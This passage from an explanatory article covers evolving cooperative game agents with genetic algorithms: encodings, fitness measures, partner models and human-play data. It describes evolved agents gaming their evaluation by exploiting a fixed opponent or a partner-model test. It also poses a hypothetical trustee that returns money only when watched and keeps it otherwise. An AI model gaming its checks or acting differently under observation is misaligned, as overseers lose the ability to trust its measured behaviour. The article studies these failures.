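# Evolving AI agents to cooperate with people: genetic algorithms, fitness criteria and what the evolved agents optimise for

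## Background: genetic algorithms, games of trust and the stand-in for the human

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It scores a set of candidate solutions, selects the better ones, recombines and randomly changes them to make new candidates, then repeats the process with the new set. The computer scientist John Holland introduced it in 1975 to study adaptation in natural systems, but most later users have applied it to optimisation, according to the review *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021).

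The candidates can be almost anything that a list of values can describe, including programs that play a game with a partner. Axelrod (1987) evolved such programs in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and described this as the first use of genetic algorithms in game theory. In his game, each side can help or cheat the other, and most of the winning programs cooperated. It is much less clear from this result how those programs would treat a person.

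### How the search works

A candidate's *genome* is the list of values that determines how it behaves, such as a table with one instruction, cooperate or defect, for every possible recent history of play. The candidates alive at one time make up the *population*, and one round of scoring and replacing them is a *generation*. *Fitness* is the number the algorithm uses to select candidates. It depends on the scores they earn in the *game environment*, which consists of the rules, payoffs, software and partners.

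New genomes come from *crossover*, which joins parts of two parents' genomes, and *mutation*, which changes a few values at random. Axelrod illustrates crossover with one parent whose seventy entries are all "cooperate" and another whose seventy are all "defect". Cutting both after the third entry and swapping the ends produces one child that cooperates in three situations and defects in sixty-seven, and another that does the reverse.

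Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent instead. The training program works on a single candidate, a network with many adjustable numbers. For each number, it calculates a derivative, which is how much the error would change if that number moved slightly, and then moves the number a small step in the direction that lowers the error. This works if the error changes smoothly with the numbers and the program can calculate the derivatives. A game with a partner often meets neither condition. Changing one entry in a strategy from "cooperate" to "defect" makes the score jump, or leaves it unchanged if that situation never came up. The score also depends on the partner's choices, which may be made by someone else's program or by a person, where the training program can't calculate derivatives. A genetic algorithm doesn't need derivatives, only a final score for each candidate.

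(It isn't alone in that. Reinforcement learning also works from rewards, without a derivative of the game. Fang, Kimbrough and colleagues (2002), in *On Adaptive Emergence of Trust Behavior in the Game of Stag Hunt*, draw the line elsewhere. Q-learning, the method they use, revises its estimate of what an action is worth after each move, while the agent is playing. A genetic algorithm searches among complete strategies, and the learning happens beforehand.)

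The genetic algorithm gets one score for a whole set of games, so it has no record of which moves earned the points. A useless habit can therefore spread because it shares a genome with a useful one. Axelrod observed this "hitch-hiking" in his simulations. Some sequences of moves hardly ever occurred, so the genome entries for them hardly affected the score, yet whole populations came to share the same entries, inherited from a few common ancestors. An evolved agent's behaviour in situations it rarely met during evolution may therefore be the result of chance inheritance rather than selection.

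Vié and colleagues compare the population in a genetic algorithm to hikers scattered over a country, who each see only the ground nearby and pool what they know to find the highest mountain. Gradient descent is like a single hiker who always takes the steepest way up. They think pooling lets the group reach the highest peak even in rough country. But when Axelrod ran his search forty times under identical conditions, only eleven runs produced a population whose typical member did substantially better than the best strategy then known. The other populations had mostly settled on a lower peak, and he would not have known a higher one existed if he had not repeated the search so often.

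### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from Fang and colleagues, with the player's points first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does: 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

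In the *iterated* version, the same two players play repeatedly and remember earlier moves, so a defection can have consequences. The best-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the partner's previous move. Against tit for tat, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating scores 5 and then 0, for a total of 5 over two moves, while cooperating on both would have scored 6.

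In Axelrod's games, which last 151 moves, two tit-for-tat players score 453 points each. A player who always defects against tit for tat scores 5 on the first move and 1 on each of the other 150, for a total of 155 to its partner's 150. The defector beats its partner but scores only about a third of what it would have scored by cooperating.

The trust game gives the two players different roles. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) designed it in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* as an investment between strangers. An investor and a trustee each start with $10. The investor sends any part of this to the trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends *s* and the trustee returns *r*, the investor finishes with 10 − *s* + *r* and the trustee with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. Their total is 20 + 2*s*, so each dollar sent adds two dollars,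 and the trustee alone decides who gets the gain. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, so an investor who expects this sends nothing.

People mostly don't play it that way. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 investors sent something, $5.16 on average, and that the average payback was $4.56. Investors therefore lost a little money on average, but trustees differed widely in how much they returned. Of the 28 trustees whose investors had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the investor had sent.

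### Cooperation, trust and trustworthiness

*Cooperation* means acting so that both sides gain, even though it involves giving something up or taking a risk. A prisoner's dilemma player who cooperates with a cooperating partner gives up the two extra points from defecting, and would have got zero if the partner had defected. *Trust* means accepting the risk of being let down by a partner, as the investor does by sending $5 to a stranger. *Trustworthiness* means not letting down a partner who has taken that risk, as when the trustee returns $7 of the $15 received despite facing no penalty for keeping it all.

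Cooperation can occur without the other two. Suppose a trustee program returns half of what it receives when the investor can see the result and may come back for another round, and otherwise keeps everything. The program does cooperate, in that both sides profit, but the investor is relying on the prospect of another round to make it return the money, and loses the stake in the last round.

If every round scored during evolution is watched, the program above and a program that always returns half earn the same fitness, so selection cannot separate them. Whichever spreads does so by luck, like the hitch-hiking entries in Axelrod's genomes. If a few rounds are unwatched and fitness still equals the agent's own earnings, the program above scores higher because it keeps the money in those rounds. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) makes the general point that in single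 encounters trust often does not pay in money, and trustworthiness never does.

Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to address this difficulty. Each pair met only once, and a double-blind procedure kept every decision anonymous, so neither reputation nor fear of punishment could explain what a trustee returned. Simulations rarely rule out other explanations so carefully, and some researchers acknowledge this. Fang and colleagues count an agent as trusting when it behaves cooperatively, and say its behaviour "indicates or at least mimics" that of trusting individuals. This seems a fair convention for studying how cooperative behaviour arises, but it gives little support to somebody who has to decide whether to rely on the agent.

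### Why a program usually plays the human's part

Having candidate agents play with people is the obvious way to score how well they cooperate with people, but it takes too long. A modest search might run for 200 generations of 100 candidates, with each candidate playing 20 games per generation so that one lucky game does not determine its score. That is 100 × 20 × 200 = 400,000 games. At ten minutes a game, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 33 years to play them all, and long before the end would no longer be typical of the people the agent will meet.

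Real searches are similar in size. Axelrod's twenty candidates each played eight programs per generation for fifty generations, or 8,000 games a run and 320,000 over his forty runs. In *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents*, Skaggs, Richards and colleagues (2024) evolved players for the Junior High Game, in which each member of a small society spends tokens every round on keeping, giving or attacking, and tries to become popular. They replaced the population after every 200 games for 200 generations, which took about 40,000 simulated games. They later tested the winners with people in 18 games with 24 volunteers.

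Records of human play are also scarce. Skaggs and Crandall (2025) had data from 66 games for their later model of how people play the same game, described in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*. Their training set held 335 records, each of one person playing one full game.

*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys systems in which a person supplies the fitness by picking which evolved images, sounds or designs to keep. The method suits these cases because nobody can write a formula for the user's taste and because, as Takagi points out, a person's judgement provides no gradient to follow. But people tire after judging relatively few generations, according to *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018). Those users only look at pictures, whereas a partner in a trust game has to play a full game with every candidate.

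One remedy in that field is to fit a model to the user's choices and use it for scoring between the user's visits. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) notes that such a model can overfit or underfit the user's most recently expressed preferences.

Research on cooperative agents uses the same solution and faces a harder version of the same problem. A *partner model* is a program that stands in for a human player during evolution, and it can be anything from a fixed strategy to a model fitted to records of human play. In *coevolution*, the candidates play other evolving candidates instead. Both methods make the search practical, but fitness then measures success with the stand-in. How far this success carries over to people depends on how closely the stand-in resembles them, which the search itself doesn't measure.

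### What the designer wants, what fitness measures, what the winner does

A designer may want, for example, an agent that helps its group prosper. The genetic algorithm selects only for fitness, a number that somebody chose because it seemed to correlate with that goal. The winning agent behaves in a way that scored well in the games it happened to play. The designer's goal, the fitness measure and the agent's behaviour can differ, and the Junior High Game is an unusually clear example.

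Skaggs and colleagues wanted agents capable of collective action, including defending their group. They computed fitness from each agent's own popularity. The evolved agents were good at forming groups and trading within them, but they almost never attacked anybody, even to protect a friend. In a simulated society of eight such agents and two programs that conspire to rob the others, the robbers finished with a mean popularity of about 147 and the agents with about 16. Agents evolved alongside robbers did better, finishing at about 72, but they stayed safe by keeping all their tokens, which meant giving up trade.

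The genome could express a better strategy than the one evolution had found. When the researchers set the values by hand so that agents struck back at whoever attacked their friends, the agents overcame the robbers and reached about 262. Then the researchers started evolution from these hand-set values, and the agents lost the ability again, with or without robbers in the training games. Skaggs and colleagues put this down to the fitness measure, which was close to what they wanted but scored each agent on its own success, and so pushed agents away from attacking others.

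In Axelrod's case the problem lay more in the partners than in the score. He wanted strategies that do well against varied opponents, and he measured fitness by the average score against eight programs, weighted to represent the 62 entries of an earlier tournament. In the eleven most successful runs, the winning strategies defected on the first move and used the reply to work out which partner they could exploit. With most of the others, they then "apologised" and returned to cooperation.

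This is an early example of an *exploit*, meaning behaviour that raises fitness through a flaw or accident of the environment rather than through the intended skill. The accident here was that the eight programs stayed in fixed proportions however badly one of them fared. Axelrod remarked that in a population where losing programs became less common, these strategies would destroy the basis of their own success. Although they all outscored tit for tat, he declined to call them better, and he expected them to do poorly in other environments. Testing such an expectation requires a *held-out partner*, one that the agent never met during evolution.

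## How a candidate agent is encoded and bred

### One generation, step by step

In this example, the starting population has four candidates for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each of which can respond only to the previous round. Five bits encode each strategy, with 1 for cooperate and 0 for defect. The first bit is the opening move, and the other four are the replies to each possible previous round, in this order: both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the candidate defected, both defected. Tit for tat would be 11010, but it isn't in the starting population.

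| Candidate | Genome | Fitness | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 11111 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Always defects | 00000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Defects first, then copies the partner | 01010 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Cooperates until the first defection, then always defects (a "grudger") | 11000 | 40 | 0.4 |

The fitness figures are made up and total 100. Each candidate's chance of becoming a parent on any one draw is its share of that total. The program draws a random number between 0 and 100, then picks the unconditional cooperator if the number is below 10, the unconditional defector if it is from 10 to 30, and so on. Programmers call this roulette-wheel selection because each candidate has a slice of the wheel proportional to its fitness.

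Refilling the population takes four draws, for two pairs of parents. The grudger is drawn 1.6 times on average, but there is a 13% chance (0.6⁴) that it is never drawn, and a 34% chance that the worst candidate is drawn at least once. Many programs therefore copy the best candidates into the next generation unchanged (elitism). In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues kept the best twenty of their thirty players each generation and bred replacements for only the other ten.

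Suppose the wheel pairs the grudger with the candidate that defects first, and crossover cuts both genomes after the first bit. Swapping the ends of 1|1000 and 0|1010 gives 11010 and 01000. The first child is tit for tat, which neither parent was. The second child opens with a defection and has a 0 for both situations that can follow its own defection, so it defects for the whole game. Its second bit, which codes for cooperation after mutual cooperation, is never used.

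Mutation then flips each bit with a small probability. If it flips the third bit of the new tit for tat, the child becomes 11110. That bit encoded retaliation, so the child now cooperates whatever its partner does. It scores the same as tit for tat with a tit-for-tat partner, but over 151 moves with a partner that always defects, it scores 0 where tit for tat would have scored 150. The two children and the two from the other pair replace the old population, and the scoring starts again.

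Under roulette-wheel selection, adding 100 points to every fitness in the table changes the chances to 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28. Selection then barely favours the fitter candidates, although they differ by as much as before. Axelrod avoided this problem by giving an average candidate one mating, a candidate one standard deviation above the average two, and a candidate one standard deviation below it none.

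Evolution strategies and population-based training are easy to confuse with genetic algorithms. An evolution strategy usually searches lists of real numbers, such as a network's weights. In its common modern form, it keeps one central list, scores many randomly shifted copies, and moves the centre towards the shifts that did well, without crossing pairs of parents. In population-based training, the candidates are networks that keep learning by gradient descent or reinforcement learning. The program periodically overwrites the weaker networks with copies of the stronger ones and randomly alters their learning settings. Most of the improvement comes from the networks' learning, whereas a plain genetic algorithm leaves each genome unchanged until breeding.

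### Axelrod's seventy entries

Axelrod's candidates could see three previous rounds instead of one. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible recent histories, and the genome has one entry, cooperate or defect, for each. Because there is no history at the start of a game, Axelrod added six entries that give the candidate's and the partner's moves in three imaginary earlier rounds. The candidate bases its opening move on these imaginary rounds, and by the fourth move it is using three real ones.

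Each genome has seventy entries with two options each, so there are 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) possible genomes, though some describe the same behaviour. A run started from random strings and scored at most 1,000 genomes (twenty candidates in each of fifty generations).

The eight opponents came from the second of two computer tournaments that Axelrod organised. The first had 14 entries from academics, plus a program that moved at random. The second had 62 entries from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. Axelrod used eight entries to represent all 62 because a program's scores against them accounted for 98% of the variance in tournament scores. But that figure came from programs written by people. Evolution could produce other kinds of program, and their scores against the eight might be much worse at predicting their scores against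 the other 54.

In most runs it produced something very like tit for tat. The evolved strategies made the same choice as tit for tat 95% of the time, and five replies turned up in the vast majority of them:

- cooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation
- defect after a defection out of the blue
- cooperate once both sides have made up after a quarrel
- cooperate when mutual cooperation has resumed after the partner's defection
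- defect after three rounds of mutual defection

Most of the evolved agents, like tit for tat, did badly against only one of the eight programs, ADJUSTER, which varies its rate of defection to test how much it can defect without retaliation.

The eleven runs that did substantially better than tit for tat had a median score above 450, compared with 428 for tit for tat, where both figures are weighted averages over the eight opponents. They scored higher by exploiting one of the eight, which meant cooperating somewhat less with two others. None of the programs that people had submitted to the tournament could do this.

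Axelrod argues that the other runs did not find it because an opening defection greatly lowers a candidate's score unless the candidate already has replies that use what the defection reveals. A population of reciprocators has no such replies, and a mutant that merely defects first dies out before it can acquire them. The encoding may also be an obstacle. The six entries for the imaginary history settled early in each run, and settled differently in different runs. If a population settles on an imaginary history of three rounds of mutual cooperation, the same table entry determines both the opening move and the reply to established cooperation. Such a candidate can't open with a defection without also defecting after any three consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation.

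Axelrod also tested whether crossover helped. In forty more runs, each child had only one parent. Only five of these runs produced strategies that substantially beat tit for tat, compared with eleven of the runs with two parents. The difference is barely significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test, so it is rather weak evidence that crossover helps.

### Other ways to write down an agent

A table of replies is easy to read and easy to cross, but it grows quickly with the number of past rounds it covers. Five rounds need 1,024 entries and ten need more than a million, nearly all of which would never come up in play, so selection would never act on them. Most alternative encodings capture more about a game with fewer numbers.

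| Encoding | What the genome lists | What a small change does |
|---|---|---|
| Table of replies | A move for every recent history | Changes one reply, which may never come up |
| Finite-state machine | For each state and each partner move, the next move and the next state | Can send the rest of the game down a different path |
| Neural network | The weights of the connections | Shifts many replies slightly, often too little to alter a move |
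| Hand-written algorithm | The settings its programmer left open | Turns one known tendency up or down |
| Personality in words | A description for a language model to act on | Depends on how the model responds to the new wording |

A finite-state machine is a set of numbered states joined by arrows. Each state has one arrow for a partner who has just cooperated and one for a partner who has just defected, and the arrow determines both the next move and the next state. A strategy that forgives the first defection but no later ones needs three states: no defections so far, one defection, and two or more. A table that covers only the last three rounds can't express this strategy, because after three rounds without a defection it no longer includes the first one.

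Ashlock and colleagues mostly used machines with sixteen states. Each machine has 32 arrows, with four bits for an arrow's destination and one for its move. One more bit for the opening move brings the total to 161 bits. A machine can also use its states to count. In *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994), Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock studied populations in which players chose their partners and a cooperating pair met for only about ten rounds on average. Some machines evolved to count roughly that many rounds and defect at the end. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), sixteen-state machines evolved an opening sequence of moves that works as a handshake and leads to mutual cooperation.

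All of this is hard to see from the genome. Smucker and colleagues found it tiresome to examine sixteen-state machines and learned more by watching pairs of them play.

The designer of a neural network agent has to choose its inputs. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) gave their networks 17 numbers, including the round number and the total defections by each side, and used as few as five intermediate nodes. Despite the title, they produced most of their strategies with an evolutionary algorithm that used crossover and mutation. The researchers, rather than the evolutionary algorithm, chose to include totals over the whole game, which a table of recent moves can't supply.

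The settings of a hand-written algorithm are the most restrictive choice and the easiest to interpret. The community agent that Skaggs and colleagues evolved for the Junior High Game, with 90 such settings, is a large example. A much smaller one comes from the partner-selection study by Ashlock and colleagues. Their players keep an estimate of what each possible partner is worth. After every round with a partner, the new estimate is

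ω × (old estimate) + (1 − ω) × (latest payoff),

and a player refuses any partner whose estimate is below a threshold τ. With a starting estimate of 3 and ω = 0.7, one betrayal (payoff 0) lowers the estimate to 2.1. When the researchers put τ in the genome and let it evolve, its average over 196 runs settled at about 2.1, the level above which a single betrayal on first meeting ends the relationship.

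Anyone can read that result directly from the genome. However, the players' average payoff stayed around 2.8, generally lower than when the researchers fixed τ at 1.6, partly because some populations became so intolerant that all the players refused one another. Evolution was also limited to behaviour the formula could express, and no value of τ produces a player that asks why its partner defected.

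A genome can also hold a personality in words, or the internal rewards from which an agent then learns while it plays.

### What an encoding makes likely

An encoding can rule out some strategies, as the three-round table rules out those that need a longer memory. It also makes some of the allowed strategies far more common than others. The evidence on how much this matters looks contradictory at first.

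Harper and colleagues evolved tables, state machines and neural networks against a library of over 170 programs, then entered them in a tournament of 176 strategies that they repeated 50,000 times. The best table averaged 2.955 points a round, the best state machine 2.952 and the best network 2.912, compared with 2.857 for the best strategy designed by a person. They concluded that the encoding hardly mattered, but it mattered more when they flipped 5% of all moves at random. Among strategies evolved for that condition, the network scored 2.534 and the state machine 2.515, but a table of probabilities scored only 2.371, behind several hand-written programs. They think two rounds of history are too few to tell accidents, probes, apologies and retaliation apart.

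Ashlock, Kim and Leahy (2006), in *Understanding representational sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with fingerprints*, compared eight encodings and found cooperation levels from 0% to over 90%. They concluded that the choice of encoding dominates how the agents behave. Ashlock and Kim (2005) had already found that cooperation dropped significantly when they changed only how the genome described the state machines, from a list of transitions between states to a set of instructions for building them.

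These results conflict less than they seem to. Harper and colleagues used a fixed library of opponents, several of which retaliate harshly, and selected the best strategy each encoding could produce. Against such opponents, cooperation is advantageous from the first generation. The other two studies measured how much cooperation emerges across a whole population, which may depend heavily on the initial population.

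The starting behaviour of a population of state machines can be calculated. In their partner-selection study, Ashlock and colleagues calculate how a random machine plays against a copy of itself. The two copies always make the same move, so the pair is always in one of 2*n* positions (*n* states, times cooperate or defect). The next transition is equally likely to lead to any of these positions. Eventually the pair returns to a position it has already visited, and from then on play repeats.

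For a machine that never defects against its copy, the opening move must be cooperation, which has probability 1/2. Then each step must lead to a cooperating position that is still unvisited, until one leads back to a position already on the path. Adding up over the number *l* of positions visited gives

P(always cooperates with its copy) = Σ (from *l* = 1 to *n*) of (*n* − 1)! × *l* / [2 × (2*n*)^*l* × (*n* − *l*)!].

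This comes to 0.25 for one state and 0.049 for sixteen. A starting population of thirty therefore contains an average of 7.5 such cooperators if the machines have one state, but only about 1.5 if they have sixteen.

The same reasoning shows why the researchers call the starting population "highly biased towards simple strategies", even though every genome is equally likely. A random sixteen-state machine visits on average about 6.8 of its 32 positions before it starts to repeat itself, and only about one machine in 200 visits more than half. The rest of the genome is there but does nothing in that game. (A different partner would bring other arrows into use, so the calculation understates what the machine might do in company.)

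The sixteen-state encoding was more expressive than the one-state encoding, but it made cooperation less likely to start. At settings where players refused defectors quickly, some populations of sixteen-state machines ended up with nobody playing anybody, probably because cooperators were scarce and a lone cooperator finds no one to cooperate with and leaves no offspring. This never happened with one-state machines. It also stopped happening at the two settings where the researchers doubled the population to sixty, which raised the expected number of cooperators to about three, although they lengthened the tournament as well.

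### Lost diversity and single bits

Crossover can only recombine differences that are still present in the population, and both selection and chance remove them. If twenty genomes have the same fitness, each has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never being picked in twenty draws with replacement. Once the parents are identical, crossover returns the same genome, and only mutation can introduce anything new.

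Smucker and colleagues tracked genetic diversity over 100 runs by counting the bits in which each player's genome differed from the others. Once a successful mixture of players had evolved, the population soon became fairly uniform. Small populations and strong elitism both tend to reduce diversity, and so can seemingly minor implementation details. Ashlock and colleagues ranked their players with a sorting routine that left tied players in their old order. Ties are frequent when most players cooperate and score 3, so older players kept their places and behaviour became more uniform. When they randomised the order, some of the patterns they had described became much rarer.

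A uniform population can still be unstable, because changing one bit can greatly alter an agent's behaviour. Suppose the states of the forgiving machine above are numbered 00, 01 and 10, for none, one or two defections. As long as the partner cooperates, the machine follows an arrow from 00 back to 00. If a mutation flips the first bit of that arrow's destination, the arrow leads to 10 instead, where the machine defects for good. The mutant cooperates twice with a partner that always cooperates, then never again. Smucker and colleagues observed jumps of this sort, and the mutants sometimes invaded populations that had been steady for many generations.

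Numerical settings have the same problem if the genome stores them as ordinary binary numbers. With sixteen bits for a threshold between 0 and 3, flipping the last bit moves the threshold by less than 0.0001, and flipping the first moves it by 1.5. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016), which evolved a two-state machine to predict choices in prisoner's dilemma experiments, used a Gray code instead, in which neighbouring values differ in exactly one bit. One flip can therefore always move a setting to the next value, although other flips still produce large changes.

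A changed bit that makes no visible difference may be more troublesome for anyone who wants to use the winner than one that does. About three quarters of the runs by Smucker and colleagues ended in full cooperation. Players in such a population rarely use their replies to a defector, so mutations to those replies don't lower fitness and they accumulate, like the flipped third bit that turned tit for tat into an unconditional cooperator. Smucker and colleagues concluded that every fully cooperative population would eventually lose its defences in this way and let less cooperative players in. Until then, players have the same fitness whether or not they can still defend themselves.

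## Who plays the human's part during evolution

A candidate that has lost its defences scores lower only if a partner attacks, so which habits survive depends on the partners it meets during evolution. Designers can use other candidates, a fixed panel of programs, models fitted to records of human play, or live people as partners. These options differ greatly in cost, and with any of them a habit can raise fitness during evolution but fail with people later.

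### Other candidates

Coevolution requires the fewest resources because nobody has to write a partner or collect data, and every game scores two candidates at once. But because all the partners come from one population, they may develop shared habits that a person has no reason to have.

Suppose two cooks work in a narrow kitchen around a central counter. They block each other unless both walk the same way round, and either direction works equally well. A pair scores 1 if their directions match and 0 if they don't. If 60% of the first generation walk clockwise and candidates are paired with each other at random, a clockwise candidate averages 0.6 and an anticlockwise one 0.4. If selection is proportional to fitness, the ratio of clockwise to anticlockwise candidates rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 2.25. It squares again each generation, to 5.1, 25.6 and then 657. After four generations,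 more than 99.8% of the population walk clockwise and average fitness is almost perfect. But the same agents would average 0.5 with people if half of those people walk anticlockwise. The designer could not detect this problem from the fitness record, because fitness rose in every generation.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks deliver as many soups as they can in a fixed time. Agents trained without human data did very well with copies of themselves but drastically worse with a "proxy human", a program fitted to records of people playing. These agents came from reinforcement learning and planning rather than a genetic algorithm, but evolved agents can have the same problem, because partners that train together can settle on conventions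 nobody else knows.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that evolve a private convention may cooperate only with partners who follow it. The sixteen-state machines that evolved a handshake, for example, required opening moves that a person would make only by accident.

### A fixed panel of programs

Someone has to write or choose the programs in a panel, but they then take little compute to run. Because the partners stay the same, scores from different generations are comparable. But selection fits the candidates to those programs' particular behaviour, as it did when Axelrod's best strategies exploited one program out of eight.

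Changing the partner can change the result completely, even with the same genetic algorithm and game. *Genetic Algorithms in Repeated Matrix Games* (Hassan and Crandall, 2013) used tables covering three previous rounds, like Axelrod's, but evolved them during a single game of 100,000 rounds, with 1,000 rounds to a generation. The partner was another learning program. One such partner, GIGA-WoLF, gradually shifts towards whichever choices have been scoring better, but does not base its choice on which moves were played in earlier rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma it ends up always defecting. The best reply is to defect as well, and the versions of the genetic algorithm that mutated more when fitness fell learned to do so. With Q-learning as the partner, the populations scored somewhat better, but never reached the 3 points a round for mutual cooperation, although Q-learning was capable of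 cooperating.

The game of Chicken gave a more troubling result. Each player either gives way or holds firm. Both get 6 points if both give way and 2 if both hold firm. If only one holds firm, that player gets 7 and the other gets 4. GIGA-WoLF learns to give way to a partner that always holds firm, so the same versions of the genetic algorithm learned to hold firm and get 7. This is the right strategy against GIGA-WoLF, but with a person who refuses to give way, it leaves both players with 2.

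A larger panel of opponents, such as the library of over 170 programs that Harper and colleagues used, makes it harder for an agent to do well by exploiting a single member, but a larger panel doesn't necessarily play more like people.

### Models fitted to records of human play

Nay and Gilligan's *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* shows how far well-known strategies are from human play. They used 135,388 decisions that Nay had pooled from several laboratories' experiments, in which people played the iterated prisoner's dilemma for real money. Their genetic algorithm evolved two-state machines and measured fitness by how well each machine predicted the human players' next moves, not by the points it scored. A population of 175 machines evolved on 108,305 of the decisions in a few seconds on a modest laptop, and the researchers kept the other 27,083 for testing. Most of the cost of making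 this kind of partner comes from the experiments that produce the records.

The best machine, which Nay and Gilligan call "noisy grim", cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. It predicted 82% of the test decisions correctly, compared with 77% for tit for tat and 72% for the grudger, usually called grim trigger. Sixteen other strategies from the research literature scored between 46% and 77%. Random guessing would score about 50%.

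This is a good result for prediction, but a partner model has to do more than predict. The model predicted single choices with 82% accuracy, and it received the true history each time. If its errors were independent, it would get ten choices in a row right about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰).

Noisy grim would also be a harsher partner than the people it describes. Once it starts defecting, it cooperates again only after a round of mutual cooperation, which can't happen while it is defecting. Apologising to this partner therefore never helps, and selection would work against candidates that apologise. Real players sometimes cooperated when the rule called for defection, which gave their partners a way back to mutual cooperation. A designer who used noisy grim as a partner would need to add occasional moves that break its rule.

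Records of human play also have gaps. Nay and Gilligan point out that two tit-for-tat players who open with the same move repeat it for the rest of the game. If both open by cooperating, the record doesn't show how either would respond to a defection. For the same reason, records of people who mostly cooperated would be a poor guide to how they respond to defection.

### Modelling a whole range of players

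Noisy grim has a further limitation: it is one machine standing in for hundreds of different people. Skaggs and Crandall wanted a model of how people vary, so they evolved a population in which different members represent different players. They worked with the Junior High Game and the community agent, which in this version has thirty settings. These determine how the agent sorts players into groups, which group it supports and how it divides its tokens. The search starts from 100 random lists of settings (parameter sets) and goes through these steps:

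1. For every round of the 335 recorded player games, the program works out how each parameter set would have divided its tokens, given the same history, and compares this with what the person did. A parameter set is a "top performer" on a record if its average error is within 0.01 of the smallest.
2. The program picks the parameter set that is a top performer on the most records and crosses those records off. It then picks the one that covers the most of what remains, and continues until it has covered every record. The chosen parameter sets survive unchanged.
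3. It breeds the rest of the next generation. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the number of records on which a parameter set is a top performer. Each value in a child has a 3% chance of being random and otherwise comes from one parent or the other. An inherited value has a 12% chance of shifting by up to 5 on a scale of 0 to 100.
4. At the end, it draws 100 parameter sets, with repeats allowed, using the same probabilities, so that common styles of play appear more often than rare ones.

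The second step protects unusual players during the search. A parameter set that alone matches a single odd record is certain to survive, whereas ordinary roulette-wheel selection would probably lose it. The final draw then restores the proportions, so with 335 records, a parameter set that matches just one has at most about a 26% chance of appearing among the final hundred.

For comparison, Skaggs and Crandall fitted the same agent with particle swarm optimisation, which here searches for the single list of settings with the smallest error over all the records. The result describes an average player, who may not match any real person. For example, if half the players keep all their tokens and half give them all away, the average player keeps half. Skaggs and Crandall also fitted a version of tit for tat with both methods. As reference points, they included agents that divide their tokens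 at random and the community agents evolved for popularity.

The researchers tested whether a society made up of one kind of agent develops like a human one. They had set aside 15 games played only by people, and simulated each one four times with each kind of agent. They compared the societies on eleven measures, including average popularity, inequality, reciprocity and the share of tokens that players gave, kept or used to attack. They combined the measures into a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each measure normally varies and how strongly the measures are correlated.

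| Agents in the society | Distance from human societies |
|---|---|
| Community agents fitted to the range of human players | 3.39 |
| Community agents evolved for popularity | 7.09 |
| Tit-for-tat agents fitted to the range of human players | 7.66 |
| Community agents fitted to the average human player | 9.22 |
| Tit-for-tat agents fitted to the average human player | 11.57 |
| Random agents | 18.82 |

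Only the society closest to the human ones was statistically indistinguishable from them (p = 0.486). With only 15 human games to compare, this is rather weak evidence that the two are alike, and people clearly changed their allocations from round to round more than the agents did. The ranking is more informative. Community agents fitted to the average human player ended up further from human societies than the agents evolved for popularity, which had learned from no human data. Both kinds gave away most of their tokens and rarely kept them or attacked. Fitting the model to human records was therefore not enough, and it also had to preserve the differences between people.

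Skaggs and Crandall then tested the closest-fitting agents, which they call hCABs, with eight experienced players in eight games, each with four people and four bots. The participants knew the split, and afterwards marked each of the seven others as a person or a bot. They were right 56.7% of the time, while the researchers put chance at 57.1%.

That chance figure, four sevenths, is what a player scores by calling everybody a bot. A player who hands out four "bot" labels and three "person" labels at random would average 25/49, or 51%. The participants did slightly better than that, though with only eight of them the difference may be luck. Either way, they found the task hard, even though the people in these games used 15% of their tokens to attack and the bots only 5%. The researchers warn against reading too much into such a small study, and add that players from other cultures might use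 strategies missing from the study's records.

### Resemblance is not cooperation

The hCABs' fitness measure rewards resemblance to people, so a parameter set scores as well for predicting a player who steals from others as for predicting one who helps them. Simulated societies of agents evolved for popularity were richer and more equal than the human ones, while the hCAB societies reproduced much of the human inequality. An hCAB is therefore a promising stand-in for a human partner, but there is no reason to expect it to be particularly cooperative.

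Even a good partner model can mislead a search. It is fitted only to situations that people got into, while evolution tries out behaviour that no one in the records faced. The model must still respond, and if its response happens to help the agent, selection will favour the behaviour that produced it. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) allowed for this risk in the Overcooked experiments in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. They tested most of their agents automatically with a program fitted to human records, but excluded those that had trained with a similar program, because such agents could easily exploit the test without being any better with people.

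### Live people, or their advice

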